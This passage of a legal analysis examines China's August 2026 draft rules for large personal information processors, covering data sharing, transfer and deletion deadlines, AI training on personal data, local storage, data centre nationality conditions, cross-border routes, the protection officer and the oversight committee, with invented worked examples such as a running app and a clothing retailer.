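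A company must obtain consent before it handles sensitive data, but it may discover that a combination of data is sensitive only after making it, so it would have to assess the likely result first. Article 18 also gives no guidance on how reliable an inference must be. With enough records about someone, a company can nearly always guess something about their health or beliefs, so a broad reading would make most large customer profiles sensitive. A narrow reading would cover only cases in which the company has drawn the inference itself, for example by tagging customers as "Ramadan shoppers". If the company classified the tagged accounts as ordinary data, the tag would be good evidence of a breach.

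### Sharing and publishing data

Article 21 requires a large processor to give priority to measures such as de-identification and aggregation before it gives data to another processor for business reasons. De-identified data does not identify a person by itself, but someone with additional information could restore the link, so the PIPL still treats it as personal information. An aggregate figure such as "3,000 runners crossed this bridge in May" normally falls outside the law. Because Article 21 requires only that these measures get priority, a booking site could still send a hotel the names of its guests.

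The company must tell people who will receive their data, how to contact the recipient, which types of data the recipient will get, and what it will do with them. The recipient must keep to those limits and obtain new consent if it changes the purpose or method. The PIPL already contains these requirements.

The draft adds a technical requirement that the company monitor and record the personal data it sends out, and keep the logs for at least six months. Article 21 links this to Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, which sets the same minimum for network logs. Article 12 of the Regulations separately requires companies to keep records of sharing for at least three years. If Morning Mile sent a batch of data to an insurer on 1 July 2027, it would have to keep the logs until 1 January 2028 and the record of sharing until 1 July 2030.

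The gap could matter in an investigation, because the logs show what left the company's systems and the longer-lasting record may show little more than what the two companies agreed. If someone discovered in spring 2028 that the insurer had received too much data, Morning Mile could already have lawfully deleted the logs, which would have been the best evidence.

The rules are stricter for publishing personal information. A large processor must first get separate consent and assess the effect on people's rights, as existing law requires. Article 22 also limits publication to the minimum necessary for the purpose and requires measures such as de-identification. A Morning Mile leaderboard could show nicknames and times but would not need full names or routes.

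Companies may use information within a "reasonable scope" if people have made it public themselves or it is lawfully public for other reasons. People can refuse, and the draft would require an easy way to do so. If the use has a major effect on someone's rights, the company needs consent.

### Deadlines for transfer and deletion

Users can already ask a company to transfer their data to another company. Article 25 of the Regulations sets four conditions: the company can verify who is asking, the person consented to provide the data or the company collected it under a contract, the transfer is technically feasible, and it does not harm anyone else's rights. Article 19 of the draft would add a deadline, which the Regulations lack.

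Suppose the CAC has adopted the draft unchanged and Ms Lin wants to move her running history from Morning Mile to a rival app.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 7 June 2027 | Lin asks for the transfer |
| Friday 11 June | Morning Mile finishes verifying her identity and her request |
| Friday 23 July | Deadline for the transfer, 30 working days later |
| Friday 3 September | Deadline if Morning Mile extends the period by another 30 working days |

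Morning Mile can extend the period only if reasonable and necessary, for example because it has received many requests, and it must explain the delay to Lin. With the extension, she could wait more than 12 weeks. She could wait even longer if verification were slow, because the 30 days start only when verification ends and Article 19 sets no time limit for verification. To detect stalling, a regulator would have to compare the date of each request with the date the company finished verifying it.

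The company must transfer the data in a common or machine-readable format and tell Lin the result. If it cannot offer a way to transfer the data, it must explain why. It can charge her only if she makes requests far more often than is reasonable, and the charge must reflect the company's costs.

On 11 June Lin also asks Morning Mile to delete an old route that starts at her front door. Article 23 requires the company to delete it "promptly" but sets no fixed deadline for doing so. If the company has a good reason to refuse, it must reply within 15 working days. The article does not say when this period starts, but if it starts with her request, the deadline is Friday 2 July. If the company has neither deleted the route nor replied by then, it would be in breach whether or not it had a good reason to refuse, so Lin has a clear date on which to complain.

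If another law requires a company to keep data for longer, or if deletion is technically difficult, as it can be with backups, the company does not have to delete the data but may only store and protect it. This exception comes from the PIPL, which also requires companies to delete data without a request once they no longer need it, stop providing the service or reach the end of the retention period.

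### Training AI models on personal data

Articles 1 to 29 of the draft, which include all the user-facing rules, do not mention artificial intelligence or AI model training. China Briefing's list of the oversight committee's tasks includes supervising the use of personal data for automated decisions, but does not mention AI model training.

The general rules would still apply to a chatbot company that wants to train its next model on users' conversations. Article 10 would require its notice to state this purpose. If users had consented only to the company using their messages to answer them, training would be a new purpose, and Article 12 would require new consent. Article 9 would weaken the argument, which the company might make, that training is part of providing a good chatbot. It limits collection to what the service needs, and a chatbot can answer a question without the company keeping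 it as training material. However, Article 9 does not settle the matter, because it concerns collection rather than later use.

Withdrawal of consent is harder to handle, because a model that has already learned from a user's conversations may still reproduce parts of them after the company deletes them from its training files. Removing one person's influence can require retraining the model. Where deletion is technically difficult, Article 23 allows the company only to store and protect the data. The draft leaves open whether a trained model contains the user's personal data. If it does, a literal reading of Article 23 would require the company to stop using the model after a single withdrawal, which the CAC is unlikely to intend. If it doesn't, the withdrawal has no effect on the model. The draft also leaves open whether training on people's public posts falls within the "reasonable scope"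 of Article 22.

Two other rules address training directly and apply to companies of any size. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to have consent or another legal ground for any personal data in their training material. Article 19 of the Regulations requires them to strengthen the security of training data.

The draft revision of GB/T 35273 would add new requirements on AI governance to these rules, according to Li and Zhou, who cite the rapid development of AI as one reason for the revision. The standard is only a recommendation, so its AI requirements would affect companies mainly when regulators use it to judge compliance with the PIPL. The new guidance on legal grounds could matter just as much for training, because a company that could justify training as part of its contract with users would not need their consent.

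## Storing data in China and sending it abroad

Under Article 13 of the August 2026 draft, a large processor must store in China the personal information it collects and produces in its operations there. The rule depends on where the company operates, not on the customer's nationality. It covers data on a French tourist who joins a hotel's loyalty scheme in Chengdu, but not on a Chinese tourist who joins at the same group's hotel in Paris. The data a company "produces" includes whatever it works out itself, such as a guest's points balance or a note that she prefers quiet rooms.

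Article 13 does not forbid a second copy abroad, but making one is a transfer, which Article 20 allows only if the company genuinely needs it and follows the export rules. Under CAC guidance, data held on a server in China is also transferred if someone abroad can view or download it, so the export rules apply when a company lets staff in Singapore view data stored in Shanghai.

### Who must already store data in China

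China Briefing writes that the PIPL already requires local storage of all personal information collected from individuals in China. This is wrong. Article 40 of the PIPL requires it of only two groups:

- operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems in fields such as energy or finance whose failure would seriously harm the country
- processors that handle the data of more people than a number set by the CAC.

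Article 40 of the PIPL requires particular groups to store personal information in China, and Article 36 extends this requirement to state bodies. Other organisations may store data abroad if they follow the rules on transfers. A bakery in Shanghai, for example, could keep its 300 customers' email addresses with a foreign newsletter service. Singling out groups in Article 40 would be unnecessary if the PIPL required everyone to store data locally.

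The mistake hides what Article 13 would add to the law. The CAC has never clearly set the number of people above which Article 40 requires a company to store their data in China. Lawyers have often assumed 1 million, a figure from the CAC's 2022 rules on security assessments, but those rules dealt with sending data abroad. On that assumption, every company with 10 million customers must already store its data in China. Article 13 would remove the doubt for designated companies, but a company with 3 million customers still wouldn't know whether the requirement applies to it.

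### What the data centre must be like

Article 14 sets three conditions for the data centre. It must be in China, which Reed Smith takes to mean the mainland, so a server in Hong Kong would not qualify. The legal representative or actual controller of the organisation that manages it must be a Chinese national. The data centre must also meet "relevant" national policies and standards.

The November 2025 platform draft had stricter rules on personnel, as the translation in Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* shows.

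| | Platform draft | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Location | China | China |
| Who must be a Chinese national | The principal person in charge of the data centre | The operator's legal representative or actual controller |
| Foreign residence rights | The person in charge may not have permanent residence or a long-term permit abroad | No condition |
| Standards | Security requirements of national standards | Requirements of national policies and standards |
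| Contract with an outside operator | Must let the client's protection officer and oversight committee supervise the operator | No express clause on their supervision |

Cooley (2025) and CMS also report the ban on foreign residence rights, which would have stopped a Chinese engineer with a US green card from running a data centre that a large platform used. Under the August 2026 draft, she or a German could run it, provided that the operator's legal representative or controller is Chinese. The CAC gave no reason for the change.

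A Chinese company's legal representative is the person registered to act on its behalf. The actual controller is whoever can direct the company in practice, through shares, contracts or other arrangements. The two are often different people, and a foreign-owned company can have a Chinese legal representative.

Article 14 joins the two with "or", so on its natural reading only one needs to be a Chinese national. A foreign-owned operator could then comply by changing its legal representative. A stricter regulator could require both to be Chinese, which would exclude foreign-controlled operators. The lenient reading also fits state-owned operators better, because they ultimately answer to a government body rather than to a person with a nationality.

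The choice between these readings matters a great deal to foreign investors. *Data Centers* (Li, 2025) explains that China regulates data centre services as telecommunications services and has traditionally required foreign investors to form joint ventures in which they hold at most 50%. In April 2024 the government began a pilot that allows full foreign ownership in designated free trade zones. On the lenient reading, a wholly foreign-owned data centre in one of these zones could serve large processors if it appointed a Chinese legal representative. On the strict reading, large processors could not use it, even though the government has opened the sector to full foreign ownership in those zones.

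The nationality condition also applies to companies that run their own servers, because Article 14 makes no exception for them. If a foreign-owned insurer manages its own data centre, the insurer's legal representative or controller must be Chinese.

The word "relevant" leaves open which policies and standards apply. Geopolitechs points out that China already has a full set of data centre standards, built around the design code GB 50174, and that the CAC could either rely on these or write new ones. The existing standards cover energy efficiency as well as security. Because the August 2026 draft no longer limits the condition to *security* requirements, a company could in theory breach a privacy rule by keeping personal information in a data centre that uses too much electricity. The CAC could prevent this by listing the standards that apply.

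Neither draft creates a licence or a list of approved data centres for personal information, although Geopolitechs calls the facilities "state-vetted". The company itself must choose a data centre that qualifies and then report the details to the CAC after designation. If it misjudges the conditions, it may learn of the mistake only after moving its data.

### What the operator must do

Existing law already requires a data centre operator to keep its clients' data safe and help them comply. Article 15 would turn this into specific tasks for any operator that stores a large processor's data. Besides maintaining internal rules and procedures, the operator must:

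- write an emergency plan for personal information incidents
- fix security flaws that affect the client's duties as soon as it finds them, tell the client, and report them to the authorities as the rules require
- tell the client about an incident immediately, contain the harm, and report to the national CAC, telecommunications and police authorities
- promptly carry out the "relevant requirements" of these authorities.

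The data centre's operator would therefore have to report incidents to the regulators itself, rather than leave that to its client. This would make a leak harder to hide, because both the company and the operator would have to stay quiet. If only the operator reported an incident, regulators would have an obvious reason to investigate.

The duty to carry out the authorities' requirements is the most open-ended. Article 15 doesn't limit it to emergencies or written requests. Operators must tell clients about flaws and incidents, but Article 15 doesn't require them to disclose requests from the authorities. If the police asked an operator for a customer's records, the company that collected them might not find out. Any limits on what the police can ask for would have to come from other laws.

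A company that uses an outside operator must sign a written contract under Article 16. The contract must cover:

- the purpose, duration and method of handling
- the storage location
- the scale and types of data
- the protective measures
- each side's rights and duties.

It must also require the operator to comply with Articles 14 and 15. Article 21 of the PIPL already requires most of these terms. The draft adds the written form, the storage location, the scale and the link to its own rules on data centres.

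The PIPL's other rules for contractors would still apply. The company must supervise the operator, which may not subcontract the work without permission and must return or delete the data when the contract ends. A cloud provider often rents space in another company's building. Article 14 doesn't make clear which of the two "manages" the data centre, so a cautious client would check both.

### Three routes abroad

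Article 20 repeats the PIPL's three main routes for sending personal information abroad. The route a company needs depends on the amount and sensitivity of the data. The thresholds come from the CAC's March 2024 Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, and companies count the people whose data they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Route | How it works | When a company needs it |
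|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | The provincial CAC office checks the application, and the national CAC decides whether the transfer may go ahead | Non-sensitive data of 1 million people or more, sensitive data of 10,000 or more, or any important data |
| Standard contract | The company signs the CAC's template with the foreign recipient and files it with the provincial office | Non-sensitive data of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data of fewer than 10,000 |
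| Certification | A professional body approves the company's arrangements for transfers | The same amounts as for the standard contract |

Certification is the newest route in practice, because its rules took effect only at the start of 2026. According to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* (2026), a certified company can send data regularly to several foreign affiliates for three years. This suits a multinational group better than a separate contract with each affiliate.

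Some transfers need none of the three routes, and Article 20 preserves these exemptions for large processors. Mondaq's *化繁为简，合规减负* lists the main ones in its account of the rules for small processors, which largely repeat existing law:

- The transfer is necessary for a contract with the person.
- The company needs it to manage staff across borders.
- Someone's life or property is in danger.
- The company has a legal duty to send the data.
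- The company does not operate critical infrastructure and sends non-sensitive data of fewer than 100,000 people in a year.

The contract exemption covers a transfer only if it is necessary for the service itself. *Checking In, Checking Out* reports that, according to a published answer from the CAC, a company may use the exemption to send a guest's details abroad for a hotel booking there, but not for a booking in China just because its servers are in another country.

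An exempt company does not have to use any of the three routes for sending data abroad. It must still assess the effect on people's rights before it sends the data, and tell them who will receive it. If it relies on consent, it needs separate consent for the transfer. It must also still keep its main records in China.

Under Article 40 of the PIPL, companies that must store data locally because of their size also need a security assessment before they send any of it abroad, unless a law, an administrative regulation or the CAC's own rules exempt them. Taken alone, this would mean that no large processor could use the standard contract or certification instead. But Article 20 offers all three routes, and the March 2024 provisions are CAC rules of the kind that Article 40 allows. Reed Smith therefore concludes that large processors can still use the standard contract, certification and the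 exemptions for less sensitive transfers. This is the better reading, though it would help if the final text confirmed it.

### When transfers must stop

A company remains responsible for data after it gets approval to send it abroad. Article 20 requires a large processor to assess the foreign recipient's management and technical measures. If the processor finds that the recipient cannot meet its duties under Chinese law or their contract, it must suspend the transfers. The PIPL already requires companies to make sure that recipients abroad protect data to the law's standard, but it doesn't expressly require them to stop transfers when a recipient can't.

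The test is whether the recipient is *able* to meet its duties, so a single mistake that it quickly corrects need not stop transfers. Article 20 doesn't explain what should happen to data the recipient already has. It also doesn't set a schedule for repeat assessments, so a company could avoid discovering problems by never reassessing the recipient. Continuing transfers after an audit had found serious faults would be clear evidence of a breach, but that evidence would exist only if someone had ordered the audit.

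Under Article 7, the CAC may also put a foreign organisation or person on a public list if their handling of personal information infringes the rights of Chinese citizens or endangers China's national security or public interest. The CAC may then restrict or ban the supply of personal information to them.

The CAC's power to put foreign organisations on this list is not new. Article 7 of the draft repeats Article 42 of the PIPL word for word, and Article 42 has applied to companies of every size since 2021. The draft adds no procedure, such as advance notice to the foreign organisation or a way to get off the list, and it doesn't give companies time to replace a listed supplier. Large processors would therefore be wise to check their foreign recipients against the list regularly and to plan how they would manage without each one.

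### A retailer with servers in Singapore

Larkfield, an invented European clothing chain, has 15 million members in China. It keeps all their data on servers at its Asian headquarters in Singapore. It also rents space in a Shanghai data centre run by a 50-50 joint venture between a Singaporean company and a Chinese company. The venture's legal representative is Singaporean. Suppose the CAC adopts the draft unchanged and designates Larkfield's Chinese subsidiary as a large processor.

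The subsidiary must bring its members' names, contact details, purchases and profiles to China, along with the data of its Chinese staff and job applicants. Reed Smith advises companies with data on overseas servers to do this. If a nightly backup still sends a full copy to Singapore after the move, Larkfield is exporting the data of 15 million people every night, and a regulator could find this by examining its network traffic. Since Article 13 has no grace period, Larkfield should finish the move before designation.

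Larkfield may keep data in Singapore only if it has a lawful route for that transfer. The table treats each transfer separately, but in practice Larkfield would have to add up the transfers that are not exempt.

| Data Larkfield wants to send to Singapore each year | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Orders from 300,000 members for collection in shops abroad | No route, as far as the order requires the data |
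| Employment records of 9,000 Chinese staff | No route, as far as managing staff across borders requires them |
| Names and purchases of 600,000 top-tier members, for a global loyalty team | Standard contract or certification |
| Birthdays and sizes of 12,000 children under 14 | Security assessment, because all data of young children is sensitive |
| A full copy of the data of all 15 million members | Security assessment |

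Larkfield should already have passed a security assessment for its present arrangement, because it sends far more than 1 million people's data abroad. After designation, it would need a better reason to send a full copy abroad than having its servers in Singapore. It could probably avoid having to justify a full copy by sending only the data each team uses. The loyalty team might manage with data on 90,000 members instead of 600,000, which would bring that transfer below the lowest threshold.

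The Shanghai data centre fails the nationality condition because its legal representative is Singaporean. Its two partners also hold equal shares, so neither clearly controls it. China Briefing warns that foreign-invested companies that rely on jointly managed or offshore-linked operators may have to replace them. Under the lenient reading of Article 14, Larkfield could stay if the joint venture appointed a Chinese legal representative. The strict reading also requires a Chinese controller, so Larkfield would probably have to move to another data centre.

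Either way, Larkfield can only ask, because the joint venture decides who represents it and could later replace a Chinese representative with a foreign one. That would make the data centre unsuitable even though Larkfield had changed nothing. Larkfield should also ask which national standards the building meets and where the operator keeps its backups.

Larkfield needs a written contract with the joint venture that contains the terms in Article 16. It would be sensible to also require several months' notice of any change in legal representative or control. To send the loyalty data abroad, the Chinese subsidiary could sign the CAC's standard contract with headquarters in Singapore. To send the children's data, it must apply to the CAC and, if it relies on consent, get separate consent from the children's parents. It would be simpler to keep the children's data in Shanghai and block access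 from Singapore.

Article 41 of the PIPL forbids companies to give personal information stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the Chinese authorities' approval. After the move, if a European court ordered Larkfield to produce a Chinese customer's purchase history and the only copy was in Shanghai, headquarters might have to choose between breaking Chinese law and disobeying the court.

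### Security, access and the objections of foreign business

Geopolitechs describes the platform draft as part of a wider move towards storing data locally, for reasons including data security, law enforcement access and conflicts between countries' laws. It also cites arrangements outside China, such as Microsoft's former use of Deutsche Telekom as a trustee for data in Germany, which resembles Apple's work with a company in Guizhou to store data in China.

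The security argument for storing data in China is strongest on supervision. Chinese inspectors can enter a building in Shanghai and examine the equipment, but they have no such power in Singapore. Storing data in China protects it much less against hackers, who can attack a badly protected server from anywhere. The operator's duties in Article 15 address that risk more directly than Article 13 does.

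Storing data in China makes it easier for Chinese police to obtain, and Article 41 makes it harder for foreign police to obtain. However, under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. This may explain why Article 14 covers who runs the data centre as well as where it is.

If that is the purpose, the lenient reading serves it badly. An American-owned operator with a Chinese legal representative would satisfy Article 14 but could still receive an order from a US court. A rule against foreign *control* would address the risk more directly, but it would burden foreign investors much more. The present wording fully achieves neither aim, so the CAC will have to choose between them.

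Foreign companies objected to local storage before the PIPL became law. In May 2021 the US-China Business Council, on behalf of more than 240 member companies, asked the legislature to remove the storage rule in Article 40. It argued that the rule differed from European and Californian privacy law, would hold back industry and would make security and risk control less effective. For example, a retailer's fraud team may spot a stolen account more easily if it can compare purchases in Shanghai and Paris. The draft's export routes reduce this problem but do not remove it for large amounts of data.

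The Council also argued that the volume of data is a poor measure of risk, because companies collect very different kinds of information. The August 2026 draft partly meets this objection by basing designation on a company's business and impact as well as its size. Once a company is designated, however, Article 13 treats all personal data alike, so the company must keep both medical records and lists of newsletter subscribers in China.

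In December 2021 the Council criticised the draft Network Data Regulations for extending security assessments too widely. It wanted China to limit the export rules to important data and data held by operators of critical infrastructure, and to write a standard contract modelled on those of the European Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China introduced a standard contract in 2023 and exempted many smaller transfers in 2024, which made it easier for foreign businesses to send copies of data abroad. It kept the storage rule, so they still cannot keep the main records outside China.

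Both drafts allow exports under the existing rules, so Geopolitechs goes too far in concluding that US and European companies will no longer be able to send personal data from China directly to headquarters. Designated companies would, however, no longer be able to keep the *only* copy at headquarters. Geopolitechs is more convincing on who gains. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent already run their own cloud infrastructure, while companies without suitable data centres would have to build or rent them. Reed Smith likewise expects the August 2026 conditions to reduce the number of eligible providers, which could raise prices for companies that rent.

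Foreign companies' views on the latest wording are harder to determine. USITO, the US technology industry group, invited its members to comment on the August 2026 draft but took no position on local storage in its notice, and no submission from the group appears to be public. The nationality condition would be an obvious subject for a submission, because adding "either" or "both" to Article 14 would settle whether foreign-controlled data centres can keep their largest Chinese clients.

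## The executive in charge of personal information and the company's internal rules

Article 25 of the August 2026 draft requires a large processor to put one member of its management in charge of personal information protection and publish that person's contact details. In the official English text of the PIPL, the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the title of this post is "person in charge of personal information protection". Cooley shortens this to "DPO", the European abbreviation for a data protection officer. The abbreviation can mislead because the Chinese draft requires a manager, while European law bars data protection officers from other work that creates a conflict of interest, which usually rules out managers who decide how the company uses data.

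A company of this size must already have a personal information protection officer, but the PIPL sets no minimum rank for the role. Article 25 requires the officer to be a member of "management" but doesn't define the term. A chief executive clearly qualifies, but a head of legal affairs two levels below may not.

A senior officer is more likely to hear of a plan before the company carries it out. In *Data Platform Organizational Structure as an Instrument to Personal Information Protection Compliance*, Zhang treats such posts as a way for the state to make a company comply through its own structure.

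### What the officer must do

Article 26 gives the officer six groups of duties:

- organise the writing of internal rules and emergency plans, and guide audits, assessments, drills and training
- guide the staff who handle personal data, carry out regulators' requirements and cooperate with inspections
- take part in decisions about personal data and promptly give an opinion on those that carry security risks
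- supervise the company's handling of data, and respond to and report incidents
- organise special rules for children under 14 and suitable protection for those aged 14 to 17
- report regularly to the oversight committee.

If data leaks or may be about to leak, the officer must immediately organise a remedy and report to the CAC's provincial office, the telecommunications regulator and the police. Suspected crimes go to the police, and possible threats to national security go to the state security authorities.

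The protection for 14- to 17-year-olds goes beyond the PIPL, whose special rules for minors cover only children under 14. Article 26 doesn't specify what the protection should include. A video app might, for example, turn off location sharing by default for 16-year-old users.

These duties partly conflict. The officer helps write the rules, advises the staff who apply them and then supervises the result. Under the Audit Measures, the officer is also responsible for the company's compliance audits. An officer who approved a bad practice has little reason to expose it later, so an audit by an outside body is more useful here than one by the officer's own team.

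The company must give the officer "necessary support". Article 26 does not mention a budget, staff or access to systems, but the company would have to describe its supporting measures in its filing after designation.

### When the company ignores an objection

The officer may report directly to the provincial CAC if the company fails, without good reason, to deal with a compliance objection, or if it deals with the objection but the outcome still breaks the law or state rules.

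Reed Smith describes only the first situation and sees the power as an internal whistleblower channel that goes beyond what is usual under the PIPL. That is fair, but the power is not entirely new. Article 65 of the PIPL already allows anyone to report unlawful handling of personal data. Companies of this size must also already appoint a head of network data security, and Article 30 of the Network Data Regulations gives that person a right to report directly to regulators about data security, whether or not the company has ignored an objection. The draft mainly adds express permission for the protection officer, which would make it harder for an employer to treat a report as a breach of confidentiality.

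Suppose the CAC has adopted the draft unchanged and designated Morning Mile, the invented running app. On 1 November 2027 its marketing department proposes sending the heart-rate records of 2 million runners to an insurer, starting on 1 December. The department relies on the general terms users accepted at sign-up. The protection officer, Ms Zhou, attends the meeting because Article 26 gives her a part in such decisions.

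On 5 November Zhou objects in writing that heart-rate records are health data, so Morning Mile needs each runner's separate consent, and that the company has not assessed the effect on runners. She asks for an answer by 19 November. Article 26 requires neither a written objection nor a deadline, but without them she would struggle to prove later that the company had ignored her.

If Morning Mile agrees to ask each runner and to do the assessment, the dispute ends. If the chief executive doesn't answer, Zhou can report the matter on 22 November. She must decide for herself how long a silence counts as a refusal, and a company could exploit this by promising to "look into it" until the launch.

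A refusal that comes with reasons is harder to judge. Morning Mile might reply that it will replace the runners' names with numbers, so the records will no longer be personal data. That reply deals with the objection, but the insurer could match the numbers to its own customers, so the records are only de-identified and the PIPL still applies. The outcome would therefore be unlawful, so Zhou can report it. If she has misread the law, she has accused her employer without grounds, and Article 26 doesn't say whether an honest mistake would count against her.

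Article 26 does not suspend a disputed decision when the officer reports it, and it sets no deadline for the CAC to respond, so the records could still reach the insurer on 1 December. Zhou may then have to report, because Article 26 requires the officer to organise a remedy and report when a serious violation could harm people's rights on a large scale. Sending out 2 million people's health data without consent would probably qualify. Many violations at a company with 10 million customers would be large in scale, so this duty could matter more than the optional report.

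Article 26 calls for the officer's opinion on decisions with "security risks", but the reporting power refers to "compliance" opinions. Under the first wording, a marketing director could argue that the officer has no say over collecting too much data, because the practice is secure even if it may be unlawful. The reference to compliance suggests that the drafters meant something wider. Using "compliance" in both places would remove the ambiguity.

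### What protects the officer from dismissal

Articles 24 to 29 contain no rule against dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an officer for making an objection or a report. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from dismissing or penalising data protection officers for doing their job.

Zhou would have some protection under general employment law. A Chinese employer needs a legal ground to end an employment contract, and a truthful report to a regulator isn't one. An unlawfully dismissed employee can seek reinstatement or double severance pay.

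Taking away a management post is easier. In Guiding Case No. 10, which the Supreme People's Court published in 2012, a court declined to examine a board's reasons for removing a general manager, because the board had followed the law and the company's articles of association. The same reasoning would probably apply to other executives a board appoints. Zhou's seniority gives her influence, but it would then also make her easier to replace, because Morning Mile could keep her on its payroll and give her title to someone more agreeable.

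The draft would at least make it visible when a company replaces the officer. The company must report the change to the CAC, and the oversight committee, which supervises the officer's work, would see someone else give the regular report. A change soon after a written objection would be a clear warning sign. A company whose officer has not objected to anything for years also deserves a closer look.

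An officer who keeps quiet about a violation also risks a fine, because Article 66 of the PIPL allows regulators to fine the individuals directly responsible. But without protection from dismissal, she could lose her job for speaking up. The CAC could fix this with one sentence that forbids retaliation and requires the company to consult the oversight committee before it replaces the officer.

### What remains of the platform draft's conditions

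The platform draft of November 2025 was stricter about who could be the officer and gave that person more power.

| | Platform draft | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Member of management | Member of management |
| Nationality | Chinese | No condition |
| Foreign residence | No permanent residence or long-term permit abroad | No condition |
| Experience | Professional knowledge and at least five years of relevant work | No condition, but auditing skills encouraged |
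| Power over decisions | Takes part and has a veto | Takes part and gives opinions |
| Direct report | At any time, to the national CAC and other authorities | After an ignored objection or an unlawful outcome, to the provincial CAC |

Only the rank requirement is unchanged. Article 25 omits the nationality, residence and experience conditions, and neither Article 26 nor the later articles on staff and access restore them or the veto. The CAC has not explained the changes.

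Foreign companies gain most from the new wording. A European retailer could appoint the German executive who already runs its privacy team in Shanghai, which the platform draft would have prevented. Dropping the experience condition is harder to defend, because a company could now give the post to a sales director with no knowledge of data protection. The Network Data Regulations partly address this by requiring the head of network data security to have professional knowledge and relevant management experience. The platform draft expressly allowed one person to hold both posts. Articles 25 and 26 of the new draft don't forbid this, and someone holding both would also have the wider right to report on data security.

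The veto would have let Zhou stop the transfer at Morning Mile on 5 November. But it would also have let one manager overrule the chief executive on almost any product, since most of a large internet company's products use personal data. Companies might have responded by choosing officers who would never use it. The new draft leaves the decision with the company, and the draft's success depends much more on how quickly the provincial CAC answers a report.

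### The seven internal policies

Article 24 requires internal rules that cover at least seven subjects:

1. classification of personal information
2. secure storage, authorised access, controlled transmission, supply to others, and checks on what staff do with data
3. risk monitoring, emergency drills and incident response
4. impact assessments and compliance audits
5. protection of minors' data
6. complaints and reports of violations
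7. awareness, education and training.

Article 51 of the PIPL already requires internal rules, classification, access limits, training and emergency plans. Reed Smith still calls the draft's list notably prescriptive and points out the separate policy on complaints, the sixth subject, which the firm translates as "complaint and whistleblower handling". The Chinese term, 投诉举报, covers reports from anyone, including customers, and Article 24 gives no special protection to employees who make them.

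A company can quickly buy seven model policies, so an inspector learns little from their existence. Articles 27 and 28 contain better tests. Business departments must have staff who look after personal data under the officer's guidance, in numbers that suit the department's size and duties. These staff must be able to carry out compliance audits. Oddly, Article 25 only encourages the officer who guides them to have the same ability.

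Article 28 limits employees to the access they need for their work. At Morning Mile, someone who answers billing questions could see a runner's payments but not her routes. The company must record access approvals and what employees do with personal data, and keep those records for at least six months. An inspector could compare the records with the policy to find out whether the billing team had opened any routes. As with the logs of shared data, however, the records may be deleted before anyone complains.

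For large processors that run platforms, Article 29 repeats the PIPL's duties to set rules for sellers and cut off serious offenders. It adds a duty to report them to the CAC at provincial level or above, which would make it harder for a platform to quietly readmit a profitable offender.

### Assessments, audits and the yearly report

The main checks on how a company handles personal data are easy to confuse because they overlap.

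| Check | What it covers | Who does it | How often | Existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Effects of a planned use on people, and whether safeguards suffice | The company | Before each use that requires one | PIPL, Articles 55 and 56 |
| Compliance audit | Whether the company handles personal data lawfully | The company or an outside body | At least every two years above 10 million people | PIPL, Article 54; Audit Measures |
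| Minors' audit | The same, for people under 18 | The company or an outside body | Every year | Regulations on the Online Protection of Minors, Article 37 |
| Risk assessment | Security of data and of its handling | The company or an outside body | Every year for important data; otherwise encouraged every three years | Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment |
| Social responsibility report | The previous year's work on personal information | The company | Every year | PIPL, Article 58; Network Data Regulations, Article 44 |

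The PIPL requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it handles sensitive data, makes automated decisions, transfers data abroad, uses contractors to process data, shares or publishes data, or does anything else with data that has a major effect on people. The company must keep the report for at least three years. Morning Mile needed an assessment before it offered heart-rate records to the insurer, and a report dated after 1 December would be evidence of a breach.

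An audit reviews what the company has already done. The 2023 draft of the Audit Measures would have required a yearly audit for companies handling the data of more than 1 million people. The final measures replaced this with the two-year cycle, so older guides may give the wrong interval. Regulators can also order an audit by an outside body if they find serious risks, or after an incident that affects the data of 1 million people or the sensitive data of 100,000.

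The audit of minors' data is more frequent and applies regardless of size. On 29 December 2025, the CAC announced that companies must file the results online by the end of each January (Tan, 2026, *China Announces Annual Filing Requirement For Audits*). The first deadline was a month later, and the CAC allowed no grace period (Yang, 2026, *A Quick 7-Step Guide*). Corporate groups can file together if they name every company covered.

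Yang also thinks an outside auditor's report can help a company in court, because Article 69 of the PIPL requires a company whose handling of data has harmed someone to prove that it was not at fault. But the report can hurt the company's case if the auditor had already found the fault and the company did nothing about it.

The rules for the risk assessment are the newest, and took effect on 20 August 2026. According to Mondaq's guide to the measures, the assessment covers whether a company handles important data securely, while the audit covers whether it handles personal information lawfully. A company must assess its important data every year, and again promptly if a major change could weaken the data's security. A hotel group without important data is only encouraged to do an assessment every three years, but designation on national security grounds would make it hard for the group to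 deny that it has important data.

The social responsibility report is the only one of these documents that the company must publish. Article 30 of the draft lists the company's organisation and internal management first among the report's contents. Under the Network Data Regulations, large platforms must also cover their protective measures, the results and users' requests. Because the company writes its own report, it can fill it with training days and awards. The CAC could make the report more useful by requiring the company to state how many objections the protection officer raised during the year and how many the company rejected.

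## Appointing the oversight committee

A company would have to set up an oversight committee within six months of designation, and its protection officer would have to report to the committee regularly. According to China Briefing, the committee needs an odd number of members and at least seven, with more for companies that have larger businesses and more users. Reed Smith and Caixin's Chinese edition both report that at least two-thirds of the members must be external and that an external member must chair the committee.

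The exact share matters because Article 58 of the PIPL only calls for a body made up "mainly" of outsiders, and China Briefing writes "primarily external members". A company that relied on either wording might appoint four outsiders to a committee of seven, which is a majority but one person short of two-thirds.

### Seven, nine or eleven members

Two-thirds of seven is 4.67, so a committee of seven needs five external members. The last column of the table applies when every member votes and a simple majority decides.

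| Members | Two-thirds | Fewest external members | Most internal members | External votes the insiders need to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.67 | 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 of 6 |
| 11 | 7.33 | 8 | 3 | 3 of 8 |

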